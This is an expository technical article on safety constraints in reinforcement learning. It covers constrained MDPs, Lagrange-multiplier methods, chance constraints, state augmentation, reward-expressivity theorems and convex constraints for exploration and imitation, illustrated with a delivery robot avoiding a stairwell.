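# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning beyond limits on cumulative cost: exploration and imitation

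## How reinforcement learning handles safety limits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) adopts, with additions, a broad definition by García and Fernández that covers problems where it matters to "respect safety constraints during the learning and/or deployment processes". Most algorithms in the field express such a constraint as a cap on the expected total of a cost. Many real requirements take other forms, such as never entering a certain room, failing in at most one run in a thousand, unlocking a door before rolling through it, or driving the way a human operator drives. The methods for these requirements take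 many of their parts from the standard method for capping expected cost.

### A delivery robot and a stairwell

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to an office. At each time step $t$ it is in some state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, such as rolling into the next corridor. The state here is the robot's position; a real robot's state would also include speed, battery charge and sensor readings. The robot's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from the mail room to the office is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. The reward $r(s,a)$ is 10 for the action that brings the parcel into the office and 0 for every other action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery on the second action is worth 9 and a delivery on the third is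 worth 8.1.

The building has two routes. The short one crosses the landing at the top of a stairwell and completes the delivery on the second action, for a value of 9. The long one follows a back corridor with two sections and completes the delivery on the third action, for a value of 8.1. An agent that maximises reward alone will learn to cross the landing, because the reward does not depend on the stairs.

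*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons why subtracting a fixed penalty for each step on the landing is not enough. Designers cannot work out beforehand which penalty will give the level of safety they want, and a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not make the earlier policies safe. The robot illustrates the first problem. Any penalty below 1 leaves its behaviour unchanged and any penalty above 1 makes it avoid the landing altogether, so no penalty reliably produces "cross the landing in at most one run in ten".

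The standard model therefore keeps safety in a separate signal. A cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 for each step on the landing and 0 elsewhere, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on its expected discounted sum. This is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action):

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

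If there are several costs, each has its own limit. A robot that always crosses the landing has $J_c = 0.9$, because the cost falls on the second step. A limit of $d = 0.09$ therefore permits a crossing in one run out of ten. The best policy chooses at random in the mail room, takes the landing with probability 0.1, and earns $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 8.1 = 8.19$. Without the limit, some deterministic policy would have been optimal.

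### A price on violations

The usual way to solve a CMDP moves the limit into the objective. It attaches a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, to the excess over the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$, and an existing algorithm can work on it unchanged. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and correcting $\lambda$ itself, with a step size $\eta$:

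$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big\}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for constraint violation. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when the policy is safer than required.

Start the robot at $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 0.5$, and suppose that in every round it finds the best policy for the current price. At a price of zero it always crosses the landing, at a cost of 0.9, and the update gives

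$$\lambda = 0 + 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.09) = 0.405.$$

A crossing now scores $9 - 0.405 \times 0.9 \approx 8.64$, still better than the corridor's 8.1. After two more such rounds, $\lambda$ reaches 1.215, a crossing scores about 7.91, and the robot switches to the corridor. Its cost drops to 0, so $\lambda$ falls, but only by $0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.045$ a round. Five rounds later, $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the robot crosses the landing again. The process then repeats every ten rounds, with one policy that crosses the landing on every run followed by nine that never do.

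The average cost of those ten policies is exactly the permitted 0.09, but one of them exceeds the limit tenfold, and none is the weighted coin, which is the actual solution. Even the correct multiplier, $\lambda = 1$, does not single out the coin. Both routes then score 8.1, so a policy that always crosses the landing maximises the combined reward just as well.

Practical algorithms change the policy in small steps instead of jumping to the best one, which reduces the swings but doesn't remove them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to the rule that updates the multiplier. The rule adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control, and badly tuned integral controllers react late. In one of the paper's runs with a simulated four-legged robot, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout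 training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The oscillation died down after the researchers added a term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to the change in cost from one policy to the next (the P and the D of "PID").

Later tests gave less favorable results. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the plain rule with the PID rule on eight simulated tasks. On a task where a small robot drives around hazards to a series of goals, with a cost limit of 10, the plain rule ended training at an average cost of 9.1. The PID rule ended at 27.5, though it earned more than three times the return. With a limit of 25, both ended above it, at 25.5 and 30.8. On a task where the robot pushes a box, also with a limit of 25, the PID rule had a higher return and a lower cost. Spoor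 and colleagues concluded that no update rule is best everywhere. They set the PID rule's derivative term to zero, so the comparison doesn't show how a fully tuned controller would perform. Still, the results show that the final cost needs to be checked against the limit. Lagrangian methods nevertheless dominate safe reinforcement learning that does not learn a model of its environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025).

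### Shares of time, and room to spare

The reason an adjustable price can recover the best constrained return at all lies in a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends, on average over runs, in each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The table gives the robot's shares, summed over actions. After a delivery, the robot stays in the office and gets no further reward or cost.

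| | Always landing | Always corridor | Landing in one run of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Landing | 0.09 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Corridor, first section | 0 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| Corridor, second section | 0 | 0.081 | 0.0729 |
| Office | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.7371 |
| Expected total reward $J_r$ | 9 | 8.1 | 8.19 |
| Expected total cost $J_c$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |

The last two rows follow from the rows above them, because

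$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

For the coin-flipping robot, the cost is $10 \times 0.009 \times 1 = 0.09$. Both totals are sums of the entries of $\rho$ with fixed weights, so both are linear in $\rho$. Every number in the last column, including the totals, is one tenth of the number in the first column plus nine tenths of the number in the second. The totals are not generally linear in the policy. For example, if the robot had to turn left at two junctions in a row to reach the stairs, its chance of getting there would be the product of two probabilities.

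The set of all occupancy measures is also convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. In terms of $\rho$, then, solving the CMDP means maximizing a linear function over a convex set under a linear limit. The problem stays convex if the constraint is convex rather than linear, such as a requirement that $\rho$ lie close to an expert's. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) used these facts in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to prove that the smallest value over $\lambda$ of $\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ equals the best return within the limit. For the robot, the minimum is at $\lambda = 1$ and equals $8.1 + 1 \times 0.09 = 8.19$, the coin's return.

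The theorem assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which says that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare: $J_c(\bar\pi) \le d - m$ for some policy $\bar\pi$ and some margin $m > 0$. The corridor route costs nothing, so the robot has a margin of 0.09. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, show what the margin is good for. It bounds the optimal price:

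$$0 \le \lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{m} = \frac{8.19 - 8.1}{0.09} = 1.$$

When the margin $m$ is small, the multiplier can be very large. The algorithm of Ding and colleagues caps the multiplier at a level that depends on $m$, so the user needs a rough estimate of the margin in advance. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) also uses the margin to build in caution, by mixing the optimal occupancy measure with that of a strictly safe policy. An equal mix of the coin policy and the corridor policy crosses the landing in one run out of twenty, which leaves half the limit unused.

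When $d = 0$, no policy can have a cost below the limit, because costs are never negative. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the bound divides by zero. In a building this small, any $\lambda$ above 1 still keeps the robot off the landing. But the update can no longer lower $\lambda$, and in a large problem, where a partly random policy nearly always has some small cost, $\lambda$ rises for as long as training lasts. A limit of zero is the natural way to write "never" in a CMDP, but cumulative limits express this and other requirements badly or not at all.

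Zero duality gap is also not guaranteed when the policy is a neural network. Paternain and colleagues show that a network which can imitate any policy to within an error $\epsilon$ loses at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Their convergence proof assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every Lagrange multiplier it encounters. They tested the method on a grid with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one, and required the agent to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the safe bridge, but when they merged grid squares into larger states, the coarsest version could not learn a successful policy.

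### When the limit has to hold

The CMDP formula constrains only the final policy. Training goes through many other policies first, and the robot then works in the building for years. Safety may matter at any point during training or deployment, and a method can satisfy the limit at one point and break it at another.

After convergence, the final policy must satisfy $J_c(\pi) \le d$. During learning, every policy $\pi_k$ that the agent tries must satisfy $J_c(\pi_k) \le d$, which is a much stronger requirement. Stooke and colleagues state both. The ten-round cycle fails even the weaker one if training stops on a round whose policy exceeds the limit. In deployment the inequality is the same, but the environment may have changed. For example, the parcels may be heavier or the landing more slippery. $J_c$ is an average over the environment in which the robot trained, so a bound on it guarantees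 nothing about a different environment.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that much benchmark work compares only the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues also recorded the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. On the 18 constrained environments of their Safety Gym suite, they tested PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without a Lagrange multiplier. The version with the multiplier had 24% of plain PPO's return and 2.6% of its final excess over the cost limit. Its cost rate, which includes the cost the limit allows, was 24.5% of plain PPO's. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm meant to keep every successive policy close to the limit, did worse on safety, with 59% of plain PPO's excess and 65% of its cost rate. Ray and colleagues concede that a run with large swings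 can have the same cost rate as a steady one. As for deployment, Safety Gym draws a new layout for every episode, which favors policies that can handle unfamiliar layouts, but all the layouts come from the same distribution.

"Exploring safely" also has two meanings. In safe exploration, every policy the agent tries while learning must satisfy the constraint. For example, a robot learning its delivery route never adopts a policy that exceeds the landing budget. In constrained exploration, the agent's goal is to visit as much of the environment as possible, and only the resulting policy must satisfy the constraint. A robot learning to map every floor may exceed the budget many times, as long as its final mapping policy stays within it.

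Some authors use "safe exploration" more loosely. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent with no advance information about the constraint cannot satisfy it with every policy it tries, because it learns whether a policy violates the constraint only after choosing it. They instead require the total violation to grow more slowly than the number of steps, and prove a bound that grows with the square root of that number, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of steps then doubles the bound on the total violation and halves the bound on the average violation per step. Because cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones in their total, nine rounds in the corridor would cancel one on the landing. This may be acceptable for wear on a wheel, but it is hardly acceptable for a fall down the stairs.

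### Learning from an expert

Imitation learning uses no reward signal. The agent learns to copy demonstrations, such as trajectories of a person steering the robot along the back corridor by remote control. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, maximises $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$, the average log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's action in the states the expert visited. Its errors compound, because a slight drift takes the robot close to a wall where the expert never drove, and there it has no example to follow. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that, in the worst case, the error grows with the square of the episode's length. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposes a method that matches the expert's occupancy measure instead. A classifier learns to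 distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the agent trains until the classifier can no longer do so. The error then grows only in proportion to the episode's length, and the agent can learn to return to familiar states after straying from them. But the agent has to run its own half-trained policies to find out which states they lead to, so unless it has a good simulator, it again faces the problem of staying safe while learning.

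## What a limit on expected total cost can and cannot express

Suppose that every episode lasts 100 steps, that the landing is the unsafe set $U$, and that each step there costs 1, without discounting. Policy A spends all 100 steps on the landing in 1% of episodes and stays off it in the rest. Policy B spends exactly one step there in every episode. Their expected costs are the same:

$$J_c(A) = 0.01 \times 100 = 1, \qquad J_c(B) = 1 \times 1 = 1.$$

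Policies A and B have the same expected cost, so any limit on that cost permits both or neither, even though A fails in 1% of episodes and B in 100%. Treating them alike is right if the harm is wear on the floor, but badly wrong if a single step can end in a fall. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) raise this objection in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a CMDP allows a violation in every trajectory as long as the expected total cost stays within the limit, whereas in driving a single collision is unacceptable.

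Discounting can even reverse the order. With $\gamma = 0.99$, policy A has an expected cost of about 0.63, while policy B has an expected cost of about 0.55 if its one bad step comes at $t = 60$. A limit of 0.6 then permits B, which fails in every episode, and forbids A, which fails in one episode in a hundred.

### Boole's bound and its price

A cumulative limit can still guarantee a low probability of failure if it is strict enough. Let $N$ be the number of steps that an episode spends in the unsafe set. The indicator of the event $N \ge 1$ is 0 when $N = 0$ and 1 otherwise, so it never exceeds $N$. Taking expectations of both gives Boole's bound:

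$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] \;=\; \sum_{t} \Pr(s_t \in U).$$

A limit of 0.01 on the expected number of violations therefore guarantees failure in at most 1% of episodes, however the violations are spread. It rightly excludes B. It also excludes A, which meets the 1% target exactly but has an expected cost a hundred times the limit. The slack in the bound is easy to read off from

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \Pr(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

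The bound overstates the risk by a factor equal to the average number of violations in a failed episode. This factor is 1 for B, so the bound is exact. It is 100 for A, so A can pass only if it fails in at most one episode in 10,000.

The guarantee also holds only if the cost is undiscounted. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that enters the unsafe set for one step in every episode, at $t = 50$, has a discounted cost of about 0.005 and satisfies a limit of 0.01. To cover a failure at the last of 100 steps, the limit would have to shrink by a factor of $0.9^{-99}$, or about 34,000.

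How much reward does the strict limit cost? Chen and colleagues bracket the answer. Let $\delta$ be the permitted probability of failure, $T+1$ the number of steps, $P^*$ the best return under the true probability limit and $\hat P$ the best return under the Boole limit. Then

$$\hat P \;\le\; P^* \;\le\; \hat P + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the Boole limit, in units of reward per unit share of time in the unsafe set. The upper bound comes from a second cumulative limit, a loose one. A policy that fails in at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes spends at most a fraction $\delta$ of its time in the unsafe set, since a failed episode can do no worse than spend all its steps there. The true problem therefore lies between a limit of 0.01 violations per episode and a limit of 1, and policy A sits exactly on the loose one.

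The upper bound can be tight, as when A is a shortcut worth 10 per episode on average and a perfectly safe route is worth 8. Under the probability limit the robot may always take the shortcut, so $P^* = 10$. Under the Boole limit it may take the shortcut in one episode out of a hundred, so $\hat P = 8.02$, and it loses 1.98 of the 2 that the shortcut could add. Always taking the shortcut adds 2 to the return and 0.01 to the share of unsafe time, so $\hat\lambda = 200$, and the upper bound is $8.02 + 200 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 10$. The theorem assumes that the policy class can represent every policy; for a neural network, Chen and colleagues add an error term. They also warn that $\hat\lambda$ depends on $\delta$, so a small $\delta$ does not guarantee a small loss.

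### Seven formulations

A safety constraint can limit expected cost or the probability of failure, among other things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common formulations. In the table, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ or $\xi_t$ is the limit.

| Formulation | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
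| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big] \le \xi$ | Average battery use per run |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbb{1}(s_t \in U)\big] \le \xi$ | Average number of steps on the landing |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \xi$ | At most one run in a hundred touches the landing |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le \xi_t$ for every $t$ | Motor heat at each moment, averaged over runs |
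| Almost-sure total cost | $\Pr_\pi\big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le \xi\big) = 1$ | No run ever drains the battery |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | $\Pr_\pi(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for every $t$ | A speed limit |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | $\Pr_\pi(c_t \le \xi_t) = 1$ for every $t$ | A speed limit that changes during the run |

Wachi and colleagues then ask which formulations reduce to which. They say that one formulation reduces to another if, for every constraint of the first form, some constraint of the second form permits exactly the same policies. If the second permits only some of those policies, it is a conservative approximation. A limit on expected visits to unsafe states reduces to a limit on expected total cost with $c_t = \mathbb{1}(s_t \in U)$, and a fixed speed limit is a special case of a changing one. An undiscounted limit on expected visits is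 a conservative approximation of the chance constraint by Boole's bound, which Wachi and colleagues take from Ono and colleagues (2015).

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that limits on total cost reduce to limits on cost at each step. They treat a limit on expected total cost as a special case of a limit on expected cost at each step, and an almost-sure limit on total cost as a special case of an almost-sure limit on each step's cost, with the limit changing between steps. If so, two general formulations remain, one that limits expected cost at each step and one that limits each step's cost almost surely. They consider algorithms for these two promising because per-step constraints are easier to handle.

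The proof uses the budget that remains before step $t$:

$$\eta_t = \gamma^{-t}\Big(\xi - \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k\Big).$$

Because costs are non-negative, a trajectory stays within its total budget exactly when the cost of each step is at most the remaining budget, $c_t \le \eta_t$. But replacing the fixed number $\xi_t$ with $\eta_t$ is a problem because the per-step limit is then no longer fixed. It becomes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$ when the constraint is on the expected total, which makes it depend on the policy being tested, and $\eta_t$ itself when the constraint on the total must hold almost surely, which makes it depend on the run so far.

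Fixed per-step limits cannot always replace a limit on total cost, as a corridor with two wet patches shows. At each patch a robot either drives through, at a cost of 1, or goes round, at no cost, and its total cost may not exceed 1. It may therefore drive through either patch, but not both. Fixed per-step limits apply to each patch separately, so if they permit one policy that drives through the first patch and another that drives through the second, they also permit a policy that drives through both, at a total cost of 2. This is true for any choice of step costs and fixed limits. The proof avoids the problem only because its limit at the second patch depends on what the robot did at the first. The limit is 1 if the robot went round and 0 if it drove through.

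So under the survey's definition, the reductions of limits on total cost to limits on single steps fail unless the robot's state includes the running total. If it does, a fixed limit on the expected running total at the last step is the original constraint, and a fixed limit that the running total must satisfy with probability one at every step is the almost-sure version. But this is a different decision problem with a larger state, and the algorithm must handle the extra variable. The reductions therefore don't show that a cumulative constraint becomes easier when written step by step.

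### Zero cost, and a flag for failure

With a limit of zero, the difference between averages and certainties disappears. A non-negative random variable has an expected value of zero only if it equals zero with probability one, and a sum of non-negative terms with positive weights is zero only if every term is. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr_\pi(c_t = 0 \text{ for every } t) = 1.$$

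With a limit of zero, the discount factor no longer matters, provided it is above zero, and neither does how violations cluster. The sign of the cost still matters, because if the robot received a cost of $-1$ for each step it mopped, mopping could offset a crossing, and the limit would no longer guarantee that the robot never crosses.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use the equivalence to apply CMDP methods to a ban on unsafe states. They criticise the usual practice of setting a positive limit, such as 25 in the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium, because even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. The equivalence establishes which policies are permitted, but not how easily training finds them. Slater's condition still fails at a limit of zero. A limit of 0.001 restores some room to spare if a zero-cost policy exists, but it also permits an average of one violation per thousand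 runs.

For a failure probability above zero there is another exact translation, which adds memory to the state. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds a binary variable $b_t$, a failure flag that starts at 1 if the first state is safe and drops to 0 for good when the trajectory enters the unsafe set:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t \cdot \mathbb{1}(s_{t+1} \notin U), \qquad \Pr(\text{no violation up to } T) = \mathbb{E}[b_T].$$

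*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a second binary variable that is 1 only at the first violation. If this variable is the cost, its undiscounted sum is 1 in a failed episode and 0 in any other, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. The expected total cost is now 0.01 for policy A and 1 for policy B, so a limit of 0.01 correctly permits A and forbids B. The sum stays finite even if an episode never ends, because an episode can have only one first violation.

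The flag at most doubles the number of states, and it makes Lagrange multipliers usable again. The 2023 paper proves that the problem with the flag has zero duality gap. Chen and colleagues, whose policies see only the original state, can bound the gap but cannot eliminate it. Adding a variable to the state in this way is called state augmentation, and it works for any requirement that a machine with finite memory could check by observing the run. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), for example, uses a similar variable for reaching a target.

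But an exact translation keeps the faults of the original. Once the flag has dropped, further violations add no penalty, so the constraint gives a robot that has touched the landing once no reason to leave. Failing on purpose can also lower the expected operating cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example with two actions. One has zero operating cost and always leads to an unsafe run, while the other has a cost of 1 and leads to a safe run half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost takes the unsafe action in half of its runs. The paper's remedy is to count operating cost only in safe runs, but it is not obvious that adding any state variable would turn that problem back into a CMDP.

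### Requirements that no added memory turns into a cumulative limit

Randomly mixing two policies is a quick way to test whether a constraint cannot be expressed as a cumulative limit. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to decide which policy to follow, the expected cost of the mixture is the average of the two policies' expected costs, because $J_c$ is linear in the occupancy measure. So if both policies satisfy a limit, or both exceed it, the mixture does too. This holds even if the policies have extra memory.

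No set of limits on expected total cost can express a limit on variance, whatever information the state contains. Suppose one route always costs 0 and another always costs 2. Each has a variance of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives a variance of 1. A variance limit of 0.5 therefore permits either route but forbids the coin flip. Wachi and colleagues mention variance constraints, which are useful in finance, but leave them out of their system of reductions. The conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a specified worst fraction of runs, is also nonlinear, since the runs that make up that fraction change with the policy.

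Convex constraints on the occupancy measure pass the first half of the test, but a single limit on expected total cost generally cannot express them. Requiring the robot to use each of two routes in at least 30% of runs takes two cumulative limits, one per route. Requiring its occupancy measure to lie within a certain KL divergence of an expert's generally takes infinitely many to express exactly, because the permitted region has a curved boundary and each cumulative limit has a flat one. A failure flag does not help, because it records events in one run, and the occupancy measure is an average over runs.

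### What the expressivity theorems prove

Most formal results on these limits concern rewards, but they carry over to costs. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a reward that depends only on the current step can express a given task, defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that some environments contain tasks that no such reward can express.

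In the looser of their two criteria for acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one. With the sign reversed, that is a single cumulative cost limit that separates the two groups. One of their counterexamples, rewritten for the robot, has two junctions, and the acceptable policies turn left at exactly one of them. Write LR for left and then right. Each turn makes its own contribution to the total, so

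$$J_c(LL) + J_c(RR) = J_c(LR) + J_c(RL).$$

If LR and RL both cost at most $d$, the left-hand side is at most $2d$, so LL and RR cannot both exceed $d$. One limit therefore cannot exclude both LL and RR while allowing LR and RL, but two limits can, by allowing at most one left turn and at most one right turn. This agrees with a result of Miura (2022), reported by Skalse and Abate, that CMDPs can express strictly more sets of acceptable policies than a single reward can.

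But the two limits work only for deterministic policies. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each junction makes one left and one right turn on average, so it satisfies both limits, yet it turns the same way twice in half of its runs. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, so this problem does not arise for them. If the state includes the first turn, a cost of 1 for repeating it and a limit of zero rule out repeated turns for random policies as well.

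The theorem of Abel and colleagues also assumes a finite environment and a fixed discount factor. It considers only the value of policies from the start state, not how the reward affects learning. Some of its counterexamples are harmless, such as two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. To test whether the other counterexamples are rare, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real safety requirements are not random sets, so the experiment does not show how often they will be inexpressible. For a specific finite case, the paper provides a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

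Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as an ordering of all policies, including stochastic ones. Their first theorem shows that when the ordering is built from several expected totals $J_1, \dots, J_k$, a single reward can reproduce it only if some weighted sum $\sum_i w_i J_i$ gives the same ordering. Maximising one total subject to a threshold on another does not give such an ordering, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Outside those cases, a CMDP therefore expresses preferences that no reward with a fixed penalty can reproduce.

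What a reward can express depends largely on whether it must order all policies. Skalse and Abate show that if a task only requires one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, some reward always expresses it. They prefer to require a complete ordering because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This is a good reason to care about rankings near the limit, but a weaker reason to care how a reward orders two policies that nobody would deploy.

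Skalse and Abate's second theorem is about attitudes to risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference with a concave function of the outcome, such as a logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and $\gamma \ge 0.5$, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. A reward on the original state therefore cannot reproduce the logarithm of the return, or any other increasing nonlinear function of it. The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in the environment. Skalse and Abate concede that it can fail in an environment shaped like a tree, where each state has only one possible history. Adding the running total to the state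 works for the same reason, because the agent can then receive the logarithm of the total at the end of a finite episode. With this kind of memory, a reward can express expected utility, but it still cannot express variance.

Memory does not help with requirements about what remains possible. A robot that must "always be able to return to the mail room" need not ever return, and if it never tries, we cannot tell from the run whether it could have. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and represent them with a reward $R(s,a,\tau)$ that also depends on the environment's transition function $\tau$. They prove that in any one environment some ordinary reward orders policies the same way, but that no single ordinary reward does so in all environments unless the dependence on $\tau$ makes no difference.

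A storeroom door may open from both sides in one building and lock behind the robot in another. Going through it should have a cost of 0 in the first building and 1 in the second, so the designer has to know which building the robot is in. Skalse and Abate conclude that ordinary rewards largely fail for modal tasks, because listing every state with a way back requires detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. Their conclusion is weaker for an agent that has a map or can learn one, since it can work out which doors lock.

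## Constraints on how often states are visited

A limit on expected total cost cuts the set of occupancy measures along one flat boundary. The convex CMDP allows curved boundaries and curved objectives. It asks for the policy whose occupancy measure solves

$$\max_\rho \; f(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\rho) \le 0,$$

where $f$ is concave and $g$ is convex. A mixture of two occupancy measures then has an $f$ at least as high as the average of their two values, and a $g$ no higher than the average. An ordinary CMDP is the case in which both functions are linear.

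Not every distribution over state-action pairs is an occupancy measure. The robot's share of time in a state must equal the share that comes from starting there plus the share that flows in from other states:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, recall that every non-negative $\rho$ satisfying these equations corresponds to some policy. That policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$, and it can choose any action in states that the robot never visits.

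### Exploring and imitating under a limit

An agent without a reward can still aim to see as much of its environment as possible. Entropy measures this coverage. It is 0 when the agent spends all its time in one state-action pair and highest when it divides its time evenly. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study constrained exploration in this form:

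$$\max_\rho \; H(\rho) = -\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\ln\rho(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\rho) \le 0.$$

The constraint may be a cost limit, $g(\rho) = \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a) - (1-\gamma)d$, or a limit on the distance to an expert.

In imitation, the distance to the expert's occupancy measure $\rho_E$ can be either the objective or the constraint. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe both versions:

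$$\min_\rho \; \mathrm{dist}(\rho,\rho_E) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J_c \le d, \qquad\qquad \max_\rho \; J_r \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \mathrm{dist}(\rho,\rho_E) \le \kappa.$$

The distance can be Euclidean or the KL divergence $\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\ln\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}$. With the KL divergence, the permitted region is a KL ball around the expert's distribution $\rho_E$. Practical imitation algorithms estimate such distances from demonstrations, and language-model training uses a related KL term on the model's outputs.

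The radius $\kappa$ is hard to interpret as a level of safety. Suppose that the expert in the delivery building crosses the landing in one run out of ten, and that $\kappa = 0.1$. A robot that crosses in every run has a divergence of 0.51, and one that crosses in half of its runs has a divergence of 0.106. The limit therefore lets the robot cross in about 49% of runs, nearly five times as often as the expert, and its return rises from 8.19 to 8.54. The robot spends so little time on the landing that even a fivefold increase in crossings changes the divergence only slightly.

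If the expert never crosses the landing, $\rho_E$ is zero there, and the divergence is infinite even if the robot crosses it only once in a million runs. The constraint then bans the landing, along with every harmless state that the expert did not visit. A designer who wants the robot to behave like the expert and also be safe should set a cost limit as well as a KL limit.

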